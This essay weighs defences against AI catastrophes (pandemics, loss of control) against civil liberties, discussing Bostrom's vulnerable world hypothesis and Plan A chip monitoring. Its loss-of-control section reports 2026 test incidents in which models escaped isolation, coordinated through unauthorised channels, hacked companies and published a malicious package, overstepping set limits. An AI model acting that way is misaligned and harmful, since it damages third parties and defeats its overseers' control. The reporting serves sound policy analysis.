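# Defending against AI catastrophes and preserving civil liberties: the tradeoff and whether it can be avoided

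## The dangers, the liberties and the claim that they conflict

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many defences against the catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause, including controls on computer chips, checks on DNA orders, scans of chatbot conversations and cleaner indoor air. Some of these defences limit what people may build, buy, publish or say in private. They therefore affect civil liberties, which are the legal protections that individuals have against power, chiefly privacy, free speech, association, movement, property and due process. People disagree about whether a society can defend itself adequately and still keep these liberties.

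In this dispute, an AI catastrophe means mass death or permanent disempowerment, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI systems that have escaped human control. Most of the argument is about pandemics engineered with AI help and loss of control over AI itself. In both cases, the main concern is frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that a capable AI model will give people who want to kill strangers in large numbers the ability to release a plague. Such people usually lack the skill and the patience, while those who have the ability have usually spent years in training and have a career to lose. Amodei also thinks that the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm, favours the attacker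 in biology. His reason is that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations.

Current models far outscore specialists on written tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, independently assessed the flagship model that OpenAI released in November 2026 in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With its biological filters switched off, the model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and well above the expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. SecureBio saw no step change, since the model did slightly better than its predecessor on some biology tests and worse on others. The scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer, so they indicate what the model can do, not how much help a member of the public would get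 from the product with its safeguards on.

In 2025, Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of hands-on tasks, some with AI models and the rest with the internet alone. Overall success rates did not differ significantly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and a new trial might find a larger benefit. The 2025 result therefore offers little reassurance about the models now on sale, but it is still a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews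 the gap between the two.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviews biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks almost never happen. Only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. The reason is partly that biological weapons are hard to make and partly that they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and cannot protect friends from it without giving the plan away. For almost any purpose a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera grants that AI lowers some barriers but argues that it makes other weapons easier too, so it has not yet changed attackers' choice of weapon much. Automated laboratories could change that choice, as could an economic upheaval that left many more people with a grievance.

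This reasoning is strongest for attackers who want something, such as territory, money or a concession. It is weaker for someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible, which is the kind of attacker Amodei has in mind. Amodei regards the gap between what a model makes possible and what disturbed people actually try as the best objection to the worry, but calls it flimsy protection because the motive needs to arise only once. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, challenge the other half of the reassurance, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard.

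Scientists are a concern as well as novices. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development. "Could have supported" is a loose standard, since much honest research on disease would also meet it.

### Loss of control

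Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. To cause it, a system would need to keep pursuing something people did not want and be good enough at getting around whatever they put in its way. Discussions of loss of control often concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but a less capable system could also cause it, even without ill will.

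In 2026 several developers found their models doing a limited version of this. The case closest to a real loss of control took place in July at OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how models under test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to. Copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to work alone, passed information to one another through channels it had not authorised. The models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests on 20 July.

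The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, and the company later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

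Anthropic at first regarded all this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, because the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task and were reckless about harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

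In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident that a configuration error cannot explain, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A configuration error did cause Meta's case, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

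None of this was loss of control in the full sense. The exercises asked the models to break into something, the usual safeguards were off in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and people did regain control. Still, the models went past limits their developers had set, and OpenAI took more than a week to understand what was happening. What this implies about far stronger systems is a matter of forecasting, and experts disagree in their forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a popular interview podcast. It found that the two sides on existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about such things as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover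 from a failure.

### The liberties

Most people use these liberties daily without noticing. Privacy lets someone ask a chatbot about a lump or a failing marriage without a stranger reading the exchange. Free speech protects the student who posts working code online and the scientist who publishes an awkward result. Freedom of association protects a group chat in which workers plan a union, and freedom of movement lets people take a train without giving a reason. The right to property includes buying a powerful computer and running what one likes on it. Due process entitles a person whose account or laboratory the authorities shut down to learn why and to contest the decision before someone impartial.

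Lawyers have traditionally framed civil liberties as protections against the state. Many AI defences would work through private companies, which already see what their customers type and can close accounts under their terms of service. A company may need only a contract clause to carry out a search for which the police would need a warrant, so a defence can reduce people's privacy without breaking any constitutional rule.

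Catastrophes also take away liberty. In the spring of 2020, governments told billions of people to stay at home because of a virus far less deadly than the worst ones biosecurity experts discuss. A fair comparison is therefore between the liberty that a defence takes away and the liberty that people would probably lose without it, including to any emergency powers a frightened government would claim after an attack.

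### Three strengths of one claim

People who say that safety from AI conflicts with liberty may mean any of three things. The weak claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some defences reduce liberty somewhat. For example, a shop that must check a buyer's identity takes away a little of the buyer's privacy, however useful the check is.

The moderate claim is that adequate defence requires giving up a great deal of liberty. The argument follows from Amodei's point about motive and ability. As long as only a few trained people can cause a mass-casualty event, a state can watch a few laboratories and leave everyone else alone. If AI gives the same ability to anyone with a subscription, the state has to watch the subscribers. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that cheap means of mass destruction would require mass surveillance. How much surveillance is needed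 depends heavily on what counts as adequate, since a defence that allows a small yearly chance of disaster needs far less of it than one that allows none.

The strong claim adds that no technical or institutional design can avoid the tradeoff. Because this includes designs that nobody has invented yet, evidence about today's tools cannot establish the claim, though a single working design could refute it. Its defenders therefore need an argument from principle. The most likely one is that a harmful intention is a fact about a person, so no one can detect it without collecting information about people. The obvious reply is that some defences do not need to detect intentions. Critics who accept the moderate or the strong claim sometimes add that forecasts such as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are incomplete if they leave out the tradeoff.

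### Moving along a tradeoff and improving its terms

A little notation keeps the three claims apart. Let L(S) stand for the most liberty that any available set of defences leaves people at a level of safety S, and let S* be the level that counts as adequate. The weak claim says that L falls as S rises, at least over some range. The moderate claim says that L(S*) is low with the defences now available. The strong claim says that L(S*) would stay low whatever anyone invented. (Liberty is of course not a single quantity, and a loss of privacy does not convert into a loss of property at any agreed rate. The notation serves only to separate the claims.)

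Moving along the curve means trading liberty for more safety, or the reverse. Improving the terms means raising the curve, so that people get more safety with the same liberty. Airport security has examples of both. Searching more passengers by hand is a move along the curve. Early body scanners in the United States showed officers a revealing image of each traveller. Later software improved the terms by showing marks on a generic body outline instead, which gave passengers back some privacy while the search for hidden objects continued.

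Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates easing the tradeoff so that people can have more safety without giving up as much liberty. His programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The concern with power complicates the tradeoff because liberty is itself part of safety. Amodei is probably more worried about the use of AI to seize or hold power than about lone attackers, and he lists AI surveillance among the means. The extreme outcome is authoritarian lock-in, meaning unaccountable rule that nobody can reverse. A monitoring system that a government builds to prevent a pandemic could help bring that about, in which case giving up liberty for it would have added less safety than it seemed to.

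### The proportionality test

Courts have long had to decide when a public danger justifies restricting rights, and many use a proportionality test. The test developed in German law, and courts in Canada, across Europe and elsewhere apply versions of it. A measure must pass all four steps of the test. A court could apply it to a night curfew during an epidemic, for example.

1. Does the restriction serve a legitimate aim? Slowing a disease is one. Keeping protesters off the streets is not, whatever the official reason.
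2. Does it work, at least to some degree? If people catch the disease mainly at work in the daytime, a night curfew may do next to nothing.
3. Is it the least intrusive means? The government has to show that no gentler measure, such as better ventilation, would achieve the aim about as well.
4. Is it worth its cost? A curfew that passed the first three steps could still take too much from too many people for the illness it prevents.

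Amodei applies something close to the third step to AI when calling for rules that "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". Amodei expects that much more significant action may one day be justified, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent danger than there was at the time of writing.

The fourth step is the hardest to apply to AI catastrophes. If a government may multiply a tiny probability by millions of deaths, almost any restriction will look justified, and the step no longer limits what the government can do. The second and third steps work better because they concern the measure and its alternatives, on which evidence is easier to get. They also guard against the common error of using the size of a danger to justify a particular power without showing that the power would reduce the danger.

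### Where a defence acts

A defence can act at many points between the making of a chip and the infection of a person, and the number of people it affects varies enormously from point to point.

A few plants make the most advanced AI chips, so a government can influence the world's supply of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, by dealing with a handful of firms. (Analysts often count compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip.) A larger group, some dozens of developers, trains frontier models. Rules on testing and release bind these companies directly. The rules are less effective for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, because anyone with the hardware can run and alter a copy.

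The buyers of synthetic DNA are a larger group, mostly laboratories and companies. The usual proposal for them is a know-your-customer rule, which requires sellers to verify who a buyer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. More than a billion people use AI, and a defence during inference, when a trained model answers requests, can involve a machine or a person reading what they ask. Some customers, however, are promised zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither the requests nor the answers and so cannot search them later. Air filters and vaccines are meant for the whole population.

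How much a defence restricts liberty depends on both how many people it affects and what it does to each of them. A filter in a school's ventilation affects every pupil but collects no information about them. An order that closes one laboratory without a hearing may wrong only a dozen people, but seriously.

Controls at narrow points miss whatever has already passed through them. Controls on new chips do little about chips already sold, and a release rule does nothing about a model already on thousands of private machines. Each gap gives officials a reason to look for a later point of control, where there are more people to watch.

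## The argument that cheap weapons require mass surveillance

People who think that safety from AI will require giving up a great deal of liberty often cite Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper discusses AI only briefly, but its reasoning applies easily to a model that could help a stranger make a plague. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks nobody has yet drawn a black one more because of luck than careful policy.

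### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb based on the idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and he could not have persuaded them to stay silent without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason and talked. It could have confiscated glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere. Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, governments would have turned to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous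 digital monitoring, with punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

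The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world today. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned crimes virtually impossible. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

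Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors gain both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up.
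- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden flaw that sensible, well-coordinated people would still set off by accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

Mass surveillance is mainly an answer to "easy nukes". A weapon doesn't have to be both very easy to make and supremely destructive to count as one. If almost anyone could build a bomb that destroys a city, hundreds of unconnected attackers might together ruin civilisation. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single team would be enough to do the same. The AI-assisted pandemic is closer to the pathogen case.

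Bostrom identifies four general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks restricting development across the board would be nearly impossible and itself a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would not protect against a sufficiently powerful weapon unless no one remained willing to use it. Preventive policing would have to catch anyone who began preparing an attack, and global governance would have to stop any state from opting out.

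Bostrom also considers narrower measures. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. He thinks restricting access to materials and instruments works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients, such as glass and batteries, are everywhere.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and, if something looks suspicious, sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors do the same job, as in most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts and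 can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the ways someone could use such a system.

The paper's cost figure is also hypothetical. Bostrom calculates that if the price of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. (For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.) He thinks the system might then pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He does not estimate the cost at present prices.

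A reliable surveillance system takes years to build, but a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction based on last week's journal article and leave the authorities only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. One safeguard he suggests is to require several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

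### What Bostrom asserts

Readers often take Bostrom's panopticon for a recommendation. Futurism's *Big Brother*, a news report on a talk he gave in Vancouver, presented him as arguing that mass government surveillance will be necessary to save humanity from its own technology.

Bostrom's own position is more limited. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. He does claim that a general ability to survive black balls, whatever they turn out to be, would require much stronger policing and global governance, though narrower measures might be enough against a particular danger. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis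 is true. He offers no overall verdict and warns that he has left aside most of the case against surveillance. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers and better air filters.

Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading. The paper's summary mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a hurried reader can miss that he is describing what a general capacity would require. He later writes that if one malicious person could use a pathogen to kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to do without continuous surveillance of its citizens. In parentheses, he allows for "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse with near-perfect reliability. Much of the later dispute is about whether such mechanisms exist.

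### The arithmetic of many actors

The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of people able to cause one. Suppose that N people could cause a catastrophe and that each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a million people have the ability and p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 63 per cent. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows either number. When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, which is the number of attacks to expect in a year. If the authorities stop some share of the attempts, the expected number falls by that share. Here are some combinations, all with p at one in a million:

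| People able to cause a catastrophe | Share of attempts stopped | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | none | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1% |
| 10,000 | none | 1% |

Limiting access can therefore substitute for watching everyone. Reducing the number of capable people from a million to 10,000 gives the same protection as catching 99 per cent of attempts by a million people. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the fourth row. Limiting access also restricts liberty, because someone must refuse a tool or a material to the other 990,000 people. But a supplier can refuse a sale without knowing what else the customer does.

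Even a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to a risk of about 40 per cent over fifty years. Anyone who finds that too high needs to reduce N or p further, or stop more attempts.

The formula also gives everyone the same p, although people differ. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which uses the same formula, points out that in the worst case, someone who acquires the skill in order to end civilisation, p is 1, and one such person is enough. Limiting access therefore works better than the table suggests if it keeps out the most dangerous people, and worse if they are the ones who get around it. The formula also leaves out the possibility that attackers imitate one another. Bostrom expects the idea of destroying a city to occur to far more people once somebody has done it.

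Bostrom expects partial reductions to help less than the formula implies. He estimates that halving the number of willing attackers might reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. A future weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers therefore helps only in the narrow range of cases where civilisation could survive half the attackers but not all of them. A hundredfold reduction, whether from limiting access or catching attackers, would help in many more cases, but it could still fail if a single successful attack is enough to destroy civilisation.

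### Whether knowledge is enough

The number of people who could carry out an attack depends on what the attack requires besides information. Sotos counts only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Designs for nuclear weapons have been fairly well known for decades, yet by this count only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. Sotos's rough proxy for biology is the 180,000 or so people who published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015.

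*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts that figure into the formula with p at one in a million and obtains a median survival time for civilisation of 3.8 years. If an attack also requires so much capital that only 2,755 entities could mount one, the median rises to 251 years. The second requirement makes a large difference, but neither median is a credible forecast. Making and spreading a pandemic pathogen takes far more than the ability to publish on genetic techniques. With the 180,000 figure, civilisation would have had only about a one in seven chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026.

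AI helps most with weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require expertise. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of weapons through AI, places biological weapons in this group. Nuclear weapons are different, because enriching uranium is physically difficult even with expert advice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had plenty of money and also tried to use biological weapons. It failed because its members did not understand the agents they were working with, and a capable model might have supplied that knowledge.

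Similar warnings have come too early before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, an older paper on what it calls the myths of the field, quotes a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off", and a later one that raised the prospect of people of average intelligence creating new organisms in the garage. No wave of attacks followed, but amateurs then had no AI system to give them expert help whenever they wanted it.

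Even if AI supplies all the knowledge, an attacker still needs equipment and biological materials, many of which come from specialised suppliers. In Bostrom's story, by contrast, the ingredients were in every home. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being free to buy a machine. The argument for watching the whole population is therefore strongest if people become able to make everything they need at home, for example with cheap machines.

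### Whether anyone would do it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He argues that human character varies so much that, for almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an older report on discussions with researchers in Switzerland, found that most participants rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years with only one large-scale case of misuse, the anthrax letters.

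A rough calculation converts that record into the annual rate per person that the formula uses. If 180,000 people had the relevant skills throughout the past 25 years, they produced one lethal attack in 4.5 million person-years, a rate of about one in 4.5 million per person per year. The rate for attempts to kill millions is presumably even lower, since anthrax does not spread from person to person and the letters killed five people. But universities had trained these scientists and laboratories had hired them. AI would extend the ability to people who have not been selected in this way, and the scientists' record is weak evidence of what they would do.

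The value of p is not fixed either. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticises Bostrom for paying little attention to how people come to want the end of civilisation, and proposes totalitarian rule as one cause. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A surveillance system that turned oppressive might therefore create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. If it stopped 99 per cent of attempts but doubled the number of people who made them, the yearly risk in the example would be 2 per cent instead of 1. A novel is weak evidence that such an effect exists, let alone how large it is, but the formula assumes there is none. Ćirković would rather work against totalitarian movements and map the possible technologies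 in advance, so that societies know which ones are dangerous.

### Whether surveillance would catch them

Cameras are useful only if preparations for an attack look different from ordinary life. Bostrom acknowledges that the success of surveillance would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether an observer can tell them from legitimate activity. Biology is a hard case because growing a virus for a weapon may look much the same as growing one for a vaccine. A system that reacts to everything resembling an attack in preparation also raises many false alarms.

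Gaps in coverage also matter. Suppose 5 per cent of the million capable people in the example live in countries that refuse to join. Those 50,000 people alone create a yearly risk of nearly 5 per cent, however well the other countries monitor their own citizens. Bostrom therefore pairs policing with global governance, which makes his solution much harder to achieve. A country that gave up its citizens' privacy on its own would lose as much liberty as if every country had joined, but would gain only a small part of the protection.

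Some people hope for surveillance that ignores everything except the gravest threats. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggests that technology might one day prevent any human from seeing the information unless there is such a threat. A commenter replied that governments would soon press to use the system against conventional terrorism, and then for other purposes. The commenter preferred targeted records, like those American gun dealers must keep of their sales for at least twenty years. Sellers of synthetic biology products could keep similar records. Leong doubted that a system that works tolerably well when one person can kill a hundred would be good enough when one person can kill millions.

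By the formula, records can do as much as a very good surveillance system if they prevent most people from obtaining the means, but they achieve little if determined attackers can easily avoid the sellers who keep records. The commenter conceded that the approach would not work for cyber weapons, which people can write on any computer, and recommended stronger cyber defences instead.

### Whether the surveillance state is a comparable danger

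The most detailed criticism of Bostrom's reasoning is Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tabarrok sets aside the misery of living under surveillance and argues that a global surveillance state would be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were the only aim.

Part of the argument is that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop an engineered pandemic without anyone having to find the attacker. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, Tabarrok reasons, people should draw faster and with more hands. If an urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, a person drawing one ball at a time will get the black ball first half the time. Drawing both together means never facing the black ball without the antidote.

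The rest of the argument is that a government tasked with preventing every dangerous invention must first stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back new industries whose owners might demand influence. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself. Even if it could protect humanity, it might not do so, just as today's governments could end harmful subsidies but do not. Tabarrok notes that conquerors and governments caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

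The first reply to Tabarrok's essay was that Bostrom does not hold the view Tabarrok attacks. Tabarrok writes that, according to Bostrom, giving the hypothesis even a small credence requires controlling and surveilling everyone on Earth. He also quotes Bostrom's sentence about unacceptable states but omits the parenthesis that allows other mechanisms. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose but pointed to the policy summary, where Bostrom does say that a general capacity would need worldwide surveillance.

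The commenter then correctly argued that a black ball, by definition, devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who assumes that a pathogen is a black ball has already assumed that masks and vaccines will not be enough. The disagreement is therefore about a factual question: whether a pathogen designed with AI would be a black ball or a grave danger that vaccines, filters and controls on materials could contain. The vulnerable world hypothesis does not settle that question, so people who use it to defend mass surveillance against AI-assisted pandemics have to answer it separately.

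Another commenter objected that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it, since the danger may need to be released only once while the antidote has to reach everyone. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative costs, and that an antidote is by definition cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear together. This answers the objection by definition, but doesn't establish that every dangerous technology has such an antidote. The same commenter thought that unusually strong monitoring of certain activities might be wise for a limited period, without a permanent world state. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back.

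Tabarrok's history shows that governments are a real danger, but it cannot show that a monitored world would be deadlier than one where plagues are cheap to make. Bostrom accepts this danger but argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Which danger is greater also depends on how much other defences have already reduced the risk of catastrophe. If the yearly risk is 63 per cent and surveillance would reduce it to 1 per cent, a surveillance state could be very dangerous and still save lives on balance. If controls on materials and better vaccines have already cut the risk to 2 per cent, surveillance can remove only one or two percentage points, and a small yearly chance of mass killing by the state would cancel the benefit.

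Tabarrok and Bostrom agree more on practical policy than on theory. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk, and Bostrom would start with such measures.

### Why the argument fits loss of control poorly

The case for mass surveillance assumes that the danger comes from a few malicious people among millions, but loss of control over AI could begin with the ordinary work of a company that means no harm. In a note, Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something dangerous. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival. The remedy is coordination among these actors. Bostrom is unsure that domestic surveillance would help and thinks it might even make conflict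 between states worse.

The same formula leads to a very different conclusion about loss of control. If twenty developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of control in a given year, the yearly risk is about 33 per cent. (These numbers are also illustrative, and developers are hardly independent, since they copy one another's methods and race against one another.) Halving either the number of developers or the chance that each one fails would lower the risk to about 18 per cent, while monitoring a billion users would change neither number.

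The difference would shrink if many more people could build or run systems capable of escaping control, either because training became cheap or because someone published a sufficiently powerful open-weight model. The number of possible causes might then reach the thousands or millions, and governments would again face pressure to watch private individuals. AI systems could also act on their own. Sotos allows that machine intelligences may be among those able to end civilisation, and to catch them a government would need to watch computers more than people. Surveillance of OpenAI's customers would not have revealed July's intrusion into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models responsible internally.

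## Monitoring chips and data centres

If loss of control is most likely to begin with a few dozen developers, governments can monitor those developers without monitoring the public. The easiest way to find a developer is to look for its computers, so most plans for slowing or supervising work on superintelligence start with AI chips and the data centres that house them.

### Why plans start with chips

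The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several technical reasons for monitoring compute. Frontier models require enormous amounts of it, and the amount used to train one has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Compute is also hard to hide, because a large cluster of chips fills a building and draws a great deal of power, while data and algorithms fit on a disk.

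The supply chain is narrow in design as well as manufacture. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so few individuals own one.

Chip controls can limit who trains powerful new AI systems and how fast. But a register of chips would not have prevented July's intrusion into Hugging Face, because it would have shown only that OpenAI was using its own computers.

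Rules for chip factories restrict property rights and commercial secrecy, and most people would never notice them. Rules for data centres can more easily intrude on ordinary people's privacy, because data centres process the requests of more than a billion people. An inspector who can see everything a data centre does can also read what its users ask.

### What Plan A would monitor

The most detailed scheme is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Since neither government trusts the other, each has to be able to catch the other cheating.

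Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, lists the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy AI chips also register and accept inspections, and they need permission to resell.
- Data centres that host the chips do the same and must have very strong protection against cyberattack.
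- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Until that is ready, cruder switches would have to do.

The plan calls the result of the last rule "mutually assured compute destruction". If one government shuts down the other's chips, it should expect to lose its own. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a long review of the debate, Vitalik Buterin considers this an advantage of the plan, because a switch that stops everyone's chips gives its owner less power than one that can cut off only chosen enemies. A shutdown would still be drastic for the public, because people who depended on AI for their work would lose access to it despite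 having done nothing wrong.

The two governments would also have to find the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through sales records. Alexander reports the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side could send auditors.

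The plan allows for the missing 1.5 per cent because the group calculates that a secret project with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This matters a good deal for civil liberties, since inspectors can limit themselves to large sites and company records. If they had to find every chip, they would need to search offices, universities and homes.

Inside a whitesite, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The plan would begin with inference-only verification, the term Lui (2026) uses in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* for confirming that the chips only run permitted models and do not train new ones. Later, the inspectors would also allow training and check that it stayed within agreed limits, which is technically harder.

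To do the first job, inspectors would tap the optical cables that carry data to and from the chips and copy the traffic. A separate computer would then rerun a random sample of the requests on the approved model and compare its answers with the copied ones. If they match, the chips were doing what the operator had declared. The plan would also add some physical limits, such as removing the fast links that large training runs rely on.

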